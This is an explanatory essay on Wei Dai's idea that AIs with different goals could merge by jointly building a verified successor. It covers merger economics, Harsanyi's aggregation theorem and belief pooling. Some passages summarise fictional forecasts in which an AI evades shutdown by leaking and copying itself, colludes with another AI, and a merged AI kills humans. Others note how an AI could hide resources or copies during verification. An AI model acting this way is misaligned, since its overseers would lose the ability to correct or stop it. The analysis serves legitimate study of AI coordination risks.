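# Merging AIs by combining their goals and checking each other's code: how far it departs from a corporate merger

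## What does a corporate merger leave unsolved, and what could AIs do instead?

An AI merger is a proposed way for two AIs with different goals to cooperate. Instead of trading with each other, they build a new system, the joint successor, to pursue an agreed combination of their goals. They check its code, hand over everything they control to it, and stop acting separately. The idea goes back to July 2008, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, posted a short message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and other far-future technology. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies, which can also trade or merge, and argued that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. The proposal is theoretical and concerns AIs whose goals somebody could write down exactly.

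### What changes hands when companies merge

Legally, a merger is very thorough. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and under section 259 of the Delaware Code, a company that merges into another ceases to exist separately once the merger takes effect. Its property, rights, powers and duties, and the debts that others owe it, all pass to the surviving company, without the two sides having to sign over each building and bank account. Its contracts pass too, since a contract consists of rights and duties. The surviving company's board then decides what happens to all of it.

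A new owner can take over an employment contract, but the employee can still resign and keeps their own goals for the job. In *Post-merger Restructuring of the Labor Force*, Gehrke, Maug and colleagues (2023) studied 1,043 German acquisitions between 1997 and 2014, involving more than 500,000 employees. By the end of the second calendar year after the deal, the acquired firms had lost on average more than half their workforce. Half of the lost jobs moved to the buyers, who filled two thirds of those positions from outside rather than with the people who had held them. Buyers caused much of the loss themselves, since it was concentrated in the roughly one third of acquired firms that closed completely. The deals were not failures, since the combined firms earned the same revenue with fewer staff. But three fifths of the people who left went to better-paid jobs elsewhere, which suggests they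 were following their own plans.

Employees who join a company because it bought their startup are especially quick to leave. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* reported a study by Daniel Kim, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, in which 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. In a later version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found that the gap was smaller when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit instead of merging it into the rest of the company.

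Employees who stay after a merger are a little less happy. Cai, Prat and Yu (2026), in *When Mergers Break the Workplace*, studied 361 mergers using reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Ratings of pay and work-life balance barely moved. Ratings of things that no contract can spell out, such as culture, management and career prospects, fell slightly, by about 6% of a standard deviation on average, and the drop was much larger in the acquired firms than in the buyers. Conflicting aims explain only part of this decline. Cai and colleagues compared the wording of the reviews with two kinds of complaint, and found that complaints about the new owners breaking an unwritten promise explained the decline better than complaints about them wanting different things from the employees, although both became more common.

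The economics paper *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) warns against treating a company as a person with intentions. It describes a company as a legal fiction that connects contracts among people whose objectives conflict. A merger joins two such sets of contracts, but the people bound by them keep the aims they had.

### The costs of trading and the costs of merging

Companies merge anyway, partly because staying separate is expensive too. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms bring work in-house when arranging it through markets costs more than directing it themselves. Oliver Williamson later worked out where the costs come from, and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for that work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), the background paper to that prize, illustrates the theory with a coal mine and a nearby power station.

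The first issue is *bargaining* over who gets how much of the gain from a deal. It takes time and money, and if it fails, the gain is lost. A power station with many mines within reach has little to haggle over, because it can buy elsewhere. If there is only one mine nearby and coal is costly to move, each side depends on the other and has a reason to spend effort pushing for better terms. Paul Joskow's studies of mines and power stations, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises, support this. The more the two depended on each other, the longer and more detailed their contracts were. In extreme cases, the contracts ran for up to fifty years, or one company owned both the mine and the power station.

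Dependence also allows *hold-up*, which means demanding better terms once the other side has made an investment it cannot take back. Suppose a supplier needs specialised machinery to serve one customer, and the two cannot agree in advance on a price for every circumstance. Once the machinery is in place, the customer can insist on paying less, since the machinery is worth little to anybody else. A supplier who expects this may buy worse machinery, or none, even if the haggling itself would be quick.

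There is also *enforcement*, making the other side do what it agreed to. If a customer takes a supplier's parts and doesn't pay, the supplier has to hire a lawyer even when its legal claim is excellent.

If one company owns both the mine and the power station, its chief executive can set the price of coal by instruction, which removes most of the haggling. But the executive can abuse that authority, as Williamson stressed, and is spending the shareholders' money. The result is *agency cost*, the loss that arises when people or systems acting for an owner pursue aims of their own. Jensen and Meckling divided it into three parts: the owner's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (guarantees of good behaviour), and a residual loss, because even a well-watched agent makes some decisions that the owner would not have wanted. If a manager books first-class flights for meetings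 that a phone call could replace, the shareholders lose the fares and also pay the auditor who reads the expense claims. Jensen and Meckling quoted Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that company directors were managers "rather of other people's money than of their own". Directors have the same problem with their vice-presidents, and so on down the company.

Finally, a party to a merger agreement can break it after it takes effect, for example by using resources that it kept back. This is called *post-merger defection*. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, describes a case. In October 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more depending on later revenue. Krafton promised that the studio's leaders would keep control of its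 operations in the meantime. By mid-2025 Krafton projected that the extra payment would be about $192 million in the base case. Its chief executive thought this was a bad deal. Krafton's lawyers warned that dismissing the studio's leaders would not cancel the extra payment, so he asked an AI chatbot for a strategy. Krafton then locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and, on 1 July 2025, dismissed the three leaders.

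A Delaware court ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the agreement. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment by 258 days, the length of his absence. Holt (2026), in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, reported a settlement a year to the day after the dismissals. Under its terms, according to Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, the chief executive stepped down again and the developers received much larger bonuses. This was an acquisition that kept the studio as a subsidiary, and a full legal merger would have left no separate studio to lock out. But the sellers got as far as they did because a court could give orders to either company, and two very capable AIs might have no such court.

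### Goals as numbers

Dai's alternative needs a more exactly defined goal than any company has. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent prefers outcomes with a higher expected number. In a follow-up message that September, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined an AI that gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 utils otherwise. The AI has no other goal, so it is indifferent between 60% and 100%, and between 59% and none.

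The word "expected" matters because agents rarely know what their actions will lead to. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted according to its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the action] × [utility of the outcome]

In another of Dai's examples, an AI finds a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. The contents are worth 3 utils to the AI, and the best other use of the dollar is worth 2. If the AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, trying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is more than 2, so it tries. If it were only 50% sure, the expected utility would be 1.5 utils, and it would keep the dollar.

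### Dai's argument

The argument in *trade or merge?* starts with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on more agency cost. Merging is better when the costs it avoids are larger than the agency cost it adds.

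Two AIs face the same choice, but they can do something that companies can't. They can create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it:

U(joint) = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A's goal counts. Why the goals should be combined as a weighted average is a separate question, and within two months Dai had found cases where two AIs would refuse to merge on these terms. The joint successor has only the agreed goal, so unlike a manager looking after other people's money, it has no private aim that needs ongoing monitoring.

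Each of the original AIs still has to verify that the new AI will try to maximise the agreed function, and it has to do this while the new AI is being built. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The message gives no reason, but a plausible one is that an existing AI could show one program and run another, whereas both sides can watch a new machine being built from the first component onwards.

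Dai then went much further, writing that if the analysis is correct, it may be that "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge ...", a single agent in charge of everything. If two AIs gain by merging, then the merged AI and its next neighbour gain by merging too, and so on until only one is left, maximising a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might come close to the same result if each changed its own goal to the common one and a trusted third party confirmed that the others had done the same. That process could stall when two blocs remain, because nobody is left to act as the third party.

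The short version of the argument has gaps. Dai lists bargaining as a cost of trading, but two AIs that merge still have to bargain over w, since a higher w is better for A and worse for B. Extending the argument from two AIs to all of them assumes that merging stays worthwhile at every size. The argument also treats an AI as maximising a utility function, an assumption Dai had argued against elsewhere. Dai replied that an AI might first deal with any goals that do not fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and that its work on the remaining goals would then look like maximisation.

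Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, asking what it would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the robots respected property law, and that this was a reasonable hope if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves, so humans could not count on it for protection. Merging could also put safer AIs at a disadvantage. An AI that allows humans to shut it down or change how it works seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, so it would lose a large competitive advantage if merging provides one.

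### Two AIs and 120 units

In a simple example, two AIs, A and B, each control some resources. Working apart, A gets 60 units of output to spend on its goal and B gets 30. If they merge, their joint successor produces 120 units from the same resources, a third more than their combined 90, perhaps because it avoids duplication. Each AI values units linearly, meaning its utility is the number of units that go to its own goal. Ten extra units are therefore worth the same to A whether it already has 30 or 90, and a coin flip between 80 units and nothing is worth as much as a certain 40.

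If there is no deal, A gets 60 and B gets 30. This pair, (60, 30), is called the disagreement point. Neither side has a reason to accept less, which leaves 30 extra units to share. A can therefore end up with anything from 60 to 90, and B gets the rest of the 120.

Any losses from trading or merging also come out of those 30 units. Suppose the figures are yearly, A and B are companies, and trading could in principle bring the same gain of 30. If they trade, haggling and enforcement use up 12 units a year, leaving 18. If they merge, managers with their own aims waste 20 a year, leaving 10, so the companies should stay separate. Now suppose A and B are AIs. Their merger might also use up 20 units, but only once, on inspecting the joint successor while it is being built. In the first year they keep 10 units, against 18 if they had traded. In the second year they keep all 30, which brings the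 merger's total to 40, against 36 for trading.

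## How would two AIs merge, step by step?

A and B, with their 60 and 30 units, stand to gain another 30 by merging. To get them, they would have to do roughly the following:

1. Agree on a program, S, for the joint successor. S contains the joint goal, including the weight w, and everything else about how the new machine makes decisions.
2. Build a machine to run S, at a site where both of them can see everything that happens.
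3. Check, while the machine is going up, that it contains the parts in the plans and no others, and that the program loaded into it is S.
4. Hand over everything they control: computers, factories, money, passwords and whatever each of them knows.
5. Shut down, and leave the joint successor to run the lot.

Shutting down is an easier step for the two AIs than it seems. An AI is a program, so once A has handed over every computer, it has nothing left to run on. If A is still running a week later, it did not hand over all of them.

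### From Freeman's proof to Dai's merger

The building step comes from a more modest proposal. In 2009 several people on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, were working out how AIs would deal with each other if each knew the other's source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had suggested that assumption. In practice, though, A could send B the code of a friendly program and keep running a hostile one.

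Tim Freeman proposed that A let itself be replaced. A and B together watch the manufacture of a new machine, A′, and both see that it runs program S. Then A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B still doesn't know what the old A was running, but no longer needs to, because a machine with known code now controls everything A used to control. The proof depends on this transfer, because if A kept its factories, B would know the code of A′ but not the code controlling the factories.

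Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by the same method if B also gave A′ everything and shut down once A′ was finished. S would then have to be a program that both AIs accept. Dai knew of no standard name for the technology and called it *secure joint construction*. Dai argued that code reading and merging are equally plausible because both would rest on this technology, and conjectured that they make the same agreements possible. This argument doesn't establish how plausible either is. When a reader objected that such rebuilding might be expensive or infeasible, Dai agreed and said that the argument assumed the technology.

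The 2009 version also puts fewer limits on S than the 2008 message did. S can be any program that both sides prefer to no deal, whether or not it maximises a weighted average. The procedure's role is to enforce the deal. When asked how it would help with bargaining, Dai replied that it wouldn't, and that the aim was to do without courts.

Another forum member wanted a version simple enough to program, so Dai described a small game that uses a construction service both players trust. Each player sends the service a program. The service builds one machine for each different program, so two identical programs produce a single machine. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine built from its program. A machine that receives a player's resources also makes that player's move in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does,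 but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose A and B each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. B submits a program that cooperates if both players have transferred their resources to it, and defects otherwise. B then transfers its resources. If A submits the same program and transfers too, the single machine cooperates for both of them and A gets 3. If A keeps its resources or submits a different program, B's machine defects and A gets at most 1. So A joins, and B has the same reason to join if A does.

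This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, but the game has another one. If B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than defect as well, and nobody merges. The service makes it safe to join a merger but doesn't guarantee that one happens. The setup also assumes that the service does all the checking, which is the step that raises most of the doubts.

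### Why a new machine should be easier to check

A later LessWrong discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, explains why a new machine might be easier to check than an existing one. B could check the existing A by attaching instruments to A's processors, copying the contents of their memory, reconstructing the program from the copy and then proving how that program will behave, but each of these steps is hard.

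One participant suggested that A could instead keep detailed logs for B to inspect at any time. But even perfect logs would only show that A is running the program it promised to run. A could also be running a second program, perhaps at a site B doesn't know about. To rule that out, B would need to know A's total computing power.

The new machine doesn't have this problem, because B knows how much hardware went into it and can account for what each part is doing. Another participant thought building a successor in a neutral place was "much more doable" than auditing somebody else's system, but admitted not knowing how the details would work.

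Being able to choose the program probably gives A and B a further advantage. Knowing exactly what code a machine runs is different from knowing what the code will do, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for working out the behaviour of every possible program. But A and B need only one program that they can both follow, so they can write S with a proof of its behaviour in mind and discard any draft that either of them finds obscure. A's existing code, by contrast, was not written for B to understand.

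The main skeptic in that discussion still thought the joint successor only moved the problem elsewhere. A might secretly build another successor that works for A alone, or might only pretend to shut down. The defender of the idea answered that the old AIs wouldn't even need to shut down, because the joint successor would outcompete them. Whether it would depends on how much A keeps. A successor that controls nearly everything A and B used to own would probably outcompete one hidden data centre, but it might not outcompete half of A's factories. The defender also suggested adding to the game a probability that each side detects cheating before it takes effect, and expected that building in a neutral place would then be the better option, though nobody in the exchange calculated this.

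By watching the construction, B can check what code the joint successor runs, but not whether A has handed over everything it owns. B is again trying to prove that something doesn't exist, this time hidden property instead of hidden code. This is arguably easier, since a factory or a power station is hard to hide, but A could easily hide a list of passwords or a spare copy of itself.

The same discussion compared the joint successor with the United Nations, which states set up and fund for a shared purpose. The doubter replied that the UN can't enforce much. But UN members kept their armies, while A and B would give theirs up.

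### One machine, two machines or a change of mind

Dai described the merger with one central machine because that version is the easiest to think about. A and B could also each rebuild themselves while the other watches, and end up as two machines running the same agreed code, each controlling what its predecessor owned. They may have to do it this way if they are light years apart, since instructions from one star would take years to reach a factory near another. The two machines would then need to detect impostors, and to keep agreeing on what to do as they learn different things. Dai expected AIs that wanted this arrangement to solve such problems themselves.

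The question of which AI changes first is harder to dismiss. Neither A nor B wants to become a machine that works partly for the other until it knows the other has made the same change. One reader of Dai's post compared this to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

The same reader suggested a way around this problem. A and B first replace themselves with machines that are identical to the originals, goals included, except that they can make promises the other can check. Each promise takes effect only if the other AI has really been replaced too. A loses nothing by going first, because its replacement acts just as A would have until B follows. Dai thought the central machine made this simpler, since A and B can write into S what happens if only one of them transfers.

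Another critic doubted that two machines cooperating under checked code really differ from one machine. Dai asked the critic to imagine two people who program a robot together, hand it everything they own and then die. It seems odd to say that the two people were a single system all along and that nothing happened when they handed everything over. Still, the critic may be right about the results, because if the two machines run the same code and stay in agreement, their factories will produce much the same things as they would under one machine.

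If two AIs can't merge, Dai's fallback is for each to rewrite its own goal and have a third party vouch for the change. This seems to take the least work of any way to get a common goal, since the AIs don't have to transfer property or build a successor. But the third party has to be competent and honest, and it has to check existing minds, which secure joint construction was meant to avoid.

Dai noticed that the supply of outsiders also runs out. Suppose only X, Y and Z are left. Z can vouch for X and Y while they adopt a common goal. After that, X and Y form one bloc and Z the other, so no outsider is left to act as a witness if the two blocs merge.

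Two blocs that can't merge might still be able to use secure joint construction to build a machine whose only job is to inspect them both and report what it finds. Each bloc would know the machine's code, which would help them trust it as a third party. The inspection itself would be no easier, because the machine would still have to work out what two existing minds are running.

### The idea after 2009

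In 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave merging a new name, the "values handshake". Two superintelligences that might otherwise fight combine into one that holds the values of both, in proportion to their strength. It is one of five ideas in Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, along with acausal trade (deals between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other) and the theory that every mathematically possible universe exists. The essay is mostly about what these ideas imply together, with little on how a merger would be engineered.

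Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, was also less about procedure. Dai now made the broader claim that AIs will probably coordinate more cheaply than humans can, and in larger groups, with merging as one example of how. Dai traced the discussion back to "at least" 2009, which leaves out Dai's own message of the year before. The post ended by asking readers whether they agreed, and the question stayed open. One of the later posts that link to it, from February 2023, has the title *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*

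By 2025 the merger had become part of the plot of a detailed forecast, AI 2027, which Alexander helped to write. The scenario follows a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 has goals its makers didn't intend and plans to design its replacement to serve those goals.

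In the scenario's darker ending, the American and Chinese AIs help their governments negotiate an apparent peace agreement in 2029 that is really a compromise between the AIs. The two AIs design a common successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and kills nearly all humans with biological weapons in 2030. Dai's formula wouldn't prevent this, because the joint goal is a weighted average of the merging AIs' goals and gives no weight to people if neither of those goals does.

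In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variation on this story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. In it, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down and deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, starts several copies of Agent-4 without its owners' knowledge and agrees to cooperate. The two AIs carry out something "akin to a 'corporate merger'" so that neither can defect. They form a new entity out of hundreds of thousands of copies of both and spread it through all of DeepCent's work.

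This merger is looser than the one Dai described. Agent-4 and Deep-1 remain separate programs, held together by their dependence on each other. The scenario mentions no new program that they agreed on and checked. They also have very little to transfer, since DeepCent's staff can still turn off the computers. Later the same month, DeepCent freezes every copy of Agent-4 and everything derived from it, but before the shutdown is complete, Agent-4 sneaks copies of itself out to cryptocurrency-mining farms and cloud providers around the world.

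In the same month of the story, two human-run American companies merge in the ordinary way. Elaris Labs absorbs NeuroMorph, gives NeuroMorph's shareholders 40% of the combined company, makes NeuroMorph's chief executive its president, and keeps its own AI as the only flagship model.

A machine called Consensus-1 also appears in this version, but with a different role. According to a reader's comment on the 2026 scenario, it enforces a treaty that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources of space and the successor of Deep-1 to 50%, and leaves the rest to be distributed through human institutions. Agent-4 and its partner keep their own goals and property, and Consensus-1 has a robotic police force to hold them to the treaty, so the arrangement is much closer to a court than to a merger.

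## Why would the joint goal be a weighted sum, and when would it not be?

A and B have to write a goal into S, the program for their joint successor, before they can build anything. Dai proposed a weighted sum of their utility functions, but they could also multiply the two utilities, or tell the successor to advance whichever goal is being met less well. The main argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarianism, the moral view that the best action produces the greatest total well-being.

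### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a group of individuals and a planner who decides for them. Mongin (1994) states it compactly. It assumes that:

- each individual ranks gambles by their expected utility;
- the planner does so too;
- if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is also indifferent.

It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

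U(planner) = a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + ... + b

The last of the three assumptions, Pareto indifference, allows zero or negative weights. To get positive weights, most versions add the assumption that the planner prefers any option that is better for at least one individual and worse for none. In an AI merger, A and B are the individuals and their joint successor is the planner.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the result with an argument about sharing fruit, which works equally well with units of output. Suppose the joint successor must choose between two coin flips. In the *shared flip*, heads gives 60 units to A's goal and 60 to B's, and tails gives nothing to either. In the *one-winner flip*, heads gives 60 units to A's goal alone, and tails gives 60 to B's goal alone.

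A has an even chance of 60 units in both flips, so A is indifferent between them. So is B, and therefore the successor has to be indifferent too. Write J(60, 60) for the successor's utility when both goals get 60 units, and count utilities from zero, so that J(0, 0) = 0. Because the successor ranks gambles by expected utility, its indifference means that

0.5 × J(60, 60) = 0.5 × J(60, 0) + 0.5 × J(0, 60)

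Doubling both sides gives J(60, 60) = J(60, 0) + J(0, 60), so the value of helping both goals is the sum of the values of helping each alone. When only A's goal is at stake, the successor has to rank gambles as A does, so J(60, 0) must be A's utility multiplied by some positive number, which is A's weight. B's weight comes from J(0, 60) in the same way.

A successor that valued equality for its own sake would prefer the shared flip, which never leaves one goal with less than the other. The theorem rules out this preference, so some philosophers and economists reject one of its assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who would respect unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain but not between gambles, and others who reject one of the axioms behind expected utility. These objections are serious in ethics, but they matter less for A and B, because each cares only about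 its own units.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but later economists proved the theorem in several other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a planner who violates the Pareto condition only slightly will still have a utility function close to a weighted sum.

### The same result from a graph

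A and B might ask why their successor should maximise expected utility at all, since Harsanyi simply assumes it. They can also derive the weighted sum without this assumption.

Every program that A and B could write for their successor is a point on a graph with A's expected utility along the bottom and B's up the side. They can also toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two programs, which lets them reach any point on the straight line between the two. The set of possible points therefore has no dents in its edge. The upper right part of the edge is the Pareto frontier, where neither AI can gain unless the other loses.

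At any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches it there and has all the possible programs on one side. The line's slope corresponds to a pair of weights, and no program has a higher weighted sum than the one where the line touches. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the weighted sum for any pair of weights is highest at a point or along a flat stretch of the frontier, and every point on the frontier has the highest weighted sum for some pair of weights.

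So A and B only have to want a deal on the frontier. An AI Alignment Forum commenter called "cousin it" argues that they would, because if a merger left them off the frontier, they could both do better by agreeing on a different one. Both arguments assume that A and B have utility functions to combine, which is far from clear for a trained neural network.

Neither argument determines which weights A and B should use. They may have to agree on a point on the frontier first, then find the weights that will lead the successor to it. In that case, the weighted sum records their deal in a form a machine can follow, but doesn't help them reach it.

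The weights have to be the same everywhere. Suppose A and B rebuild themselves as two machines near different stars. The first gives their goals equal weight, and the second gives A's goal twice the weight of B's. At the margin, the second machine could make one fewer unit for A and two more for B, while the first made one more for A and one fewer for B. A's total would stay the same and B's would rise by one, so the original plan wasn't on the frontier. The weights can't depend on circumstances either. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that under Harsanyi's assumptions the same weights apply in every state of the world.

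### What a weight of one half means

Equal weights mean nothing until A and B have agreed on a scale for each utility function. This is because a utility function only describes how an agent chooses among gambles, and multiplying all its numbers by ten changes none of those choices.

Suppose A and B both count their utility in units of output. With equal weights, the successor values a unit for A's goal as much as a unit for B's. If A instead counts in tenths of a unit, each unit counts as 10 utils. A's preferences haven't changed, but a successor with equal weights will now value A's units ten times as highly as B's. To restore the original deal, A and B would have to cut A's weight to 1/11 and raise B's to 10/11.

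So an argument about weights can always turn into an argument about scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk similarly point out that because the unit of each scale is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the scales and just add the utilities.

### Dividing 120 units

In the running example, the joint successor has 120 units to divide, and A and B, whose utilities are linear, would get 60 and 30 without a deal. If a units go to A's goal, the successor's utility is

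w × a + (1 − w) × (120 − a)

If w is 0.6, each unit the successor moves from B's goal to A's adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4, so it moves them all. A gets 120 units and B gets nothing, which leaves B worse off than if it had kept its 30. The same happens for any weight above one half. If w is below one half, B gets everything. At exactly one half, every division is worth 60, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another.

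A and B can get around this by drawing the weight at random. Suppose they want to gain equally from the merger, which means 75 units for A and 45 for B. They can use a lottery that gives A the higher weight 62.5% of the time and B the higher weight otherwise. On average, A gets 0.625 × 120 = 75 units and B gets 0.375 × 120 = 45. Both prefer this to no deal, as they would any lottery that gives A between a 50% and 75% chance. But the loser gets nothing and would want to back out after seeing the result, so they should hold the draw only after both have handed everything over.

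Dai had run into this problem in September 2008, with the AI that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe to become paperclips. Suppose its rival wants at least 60% to become staples, and the two are evenly matched. They can't both succeed, and each would agree to merge only if its goal kept roughly an even chance. But a successor that maximises a weighted sum would value an even gamble between paperclips and staples at the average of the two certain outcomes, so it could never prefer the gamble to both of them. It would pick one, and the AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Each AI keeps its even chance if they agree to draw lots to decide which goal the successor gets, and the goal itself then needs no randomness.

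Most goals are probably less extreme than these. Suppose instead that each AI's utility is the square root of its units, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The successor now maximises

w × √a + (1 − w) × √(120 − a)

The successor assigns units to A's goal until the next unit would add the same weighted amount to either goal. At that point, the ratio of A's units to B's equals the square of w / (1 − w), where w is the weight on A. For 75 and 45 units the ratio is 5/3, so w is about 0.56. With that weight the successor divides the output 75 to 45 every time, without a lottery.

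Both AIs would now refuse the lottery. A's expected utility from a 62.5% chance of 120 units is 0.625 × √120, or about 6.8, while the 60 units it gets without a deal are worth about 7.7. For B, the lottery is worth about 4.1, while the 30 units it gets without a deal are worth about 5.5.

With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line, and a fixed weight picks out either one end or the whole line. With square-root utilities, the frontier is curved, and each weight picks out a single point. Cousin it expects most real goals to give a curved frontier, so that merging AIs would seldom need to toss a coin. This seems plausible for AIs with many different uses for their resources, though an AI that just wants as many paperclips as possible might well have linear utility.

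A and B could also try to avoid arguing about the weights by adopting a standard rule. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* examines a rule that rescales each utility function to run from zero to one, then gives both equal weight. Over a random series of future bargaining problems drawn from certain kinds of distribution, this rule gives everyone a higher expected utility than any other rule that doesn't depend on the original scales.

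A and B would still have to decide which outcomes count as zero and one. If both have square-root utilities and the scales cover every way of dividing 120 units, their utility functions have the same range, so the successor divides the output 60 to 60 and A gains nothing from the merger. If the scales cover only the divisions that both AIs would accept, A's share runs from 60 to 90 units and B's from 30 to 60. A's utility varies less over its range, so rescaling stretches it more, and the successor gives A about 75.5 units and B about 44.5. A would insist on the narrower range and B on the wider one, so they would have to bargain again.

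### When one goal is harder to satisfy

With linear utilities and equal weights, A and B could also write a tie-breaking rule into S, such as "if all divisions are equally good, give A 75 units and B 45". But the rule would apply only to an exact tie, so if a unit for A's goal turned out to cost 1% less than a unit for B's, A's goal would get everything.

A reader of Dai's 2019 post objected to weighted sums in general because one goal may turn out to be much easier to satisfy than the other, and the joint successor will then ignore the harder one completely. Chance may decide which goal is easier, so the AIs can't fully correct for this by adjusting the weights in advance.

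With linear utilities, a weighted sum can give all the resources to one goal, but A and B may accept that. Suppose a discovery will soon let the same resources produce more for one of the two goals, and each goal is equally likely to benefit. The successor's resources will then produce 132 units for the goal that benefits or 120 for the other. With equal weights, all the resources go to the goal that benefits, so each AI has an even chance of 132 units or nothing, which is 66 on average. If they divided the resources equally, each would get either 66 or 60, which is 63 on average. Both do better on average by accepting that their goal may get nothing. But if A's goal is much more likely to benefit, B should refuse equal weights.

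With square-root utilities, the successor always puts some resources into the harder goal, though that goal can still lose a lot. Suppose A and B merge with the weight of about 0.56 on A, and they then find that each unit for B's goal takes twice the resources they expected. The successor produces about 92 units for A's goal instead of 75, and about 14 for B's instead of 45. B could still have made 15 units with its own resources if it had stayed independent, so the merger leaves it slightly worse off.

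B could demand a rule in S that guarantees it a minimum. But if the guarantee takes them off the Pareto frontier, both would do better on average under some other weighted sum, such as one with a higher weight for B and no guarantee. This reasoning depends on B being able to list everything that might go wrong and give each possibility a probability. If B expects surprises that it can't list, it has a good reason to want the guarantee anyway.

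### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. A and B are indifferent between the shared flip and the one-winner flip only because they both think the coin is fair. But two AIs that have seen different evidence may disagree about the chances of almost anything.

Dai addressed this in the first message, in a closing note for "nit-picking decision theorists". Dai wrote that the joint successor should use a linear combination of the two AIs' prior probabilities as well as a linear combination of their utility functions. If A thinks an event is 90% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely, then with equal weights the successor starts at 50%.

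A successor built this way may refuse to do things that A and B both want. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both want to fight. A planner who averaged their beliefs and utilities would call off the duel, because the average utility of fighting is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2 whoever wins.

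Other ways of combining beliefs have similar problems. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone. They proved that any such procedure must combine beliefs dictatorially, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores the others'.

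Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reached similar conclusions in Leonard Savage's standard framework for decisions with subjective probabilities. With a weak Pareto condition, only dictatorial rules work, and with a strong one, no rule works. Both results need technical restrictions on how the members' beliefs and utilities relate to one another, and without them there may be other solutions. Mongin later wrote that nearly everyone who had studied such problems had found that the Pareto condition conflicts with requiring the group itself to follow Bayesian decision theory.

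Gilboa and colleagues blame the Pareto condition. The two gentlemen agree on the duel only because they have opposite beliefs about who will win as well as opposite wishes, and society need not respect a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. They therefore apply the condition only to choices where everybody agrees on the probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility function must be a linear combination of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities must be a linear combination of their probabilities. This is the rule Dai had suggested.

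That is a good argument for a government to act on, since it can protect people from their own mistakes, but it is much weaker for two AIs deciding whether to merge. No one can overrule A and B, and each judges the merger by its own beliefs. If both would prefer a successor that fights the duel, they can build it.

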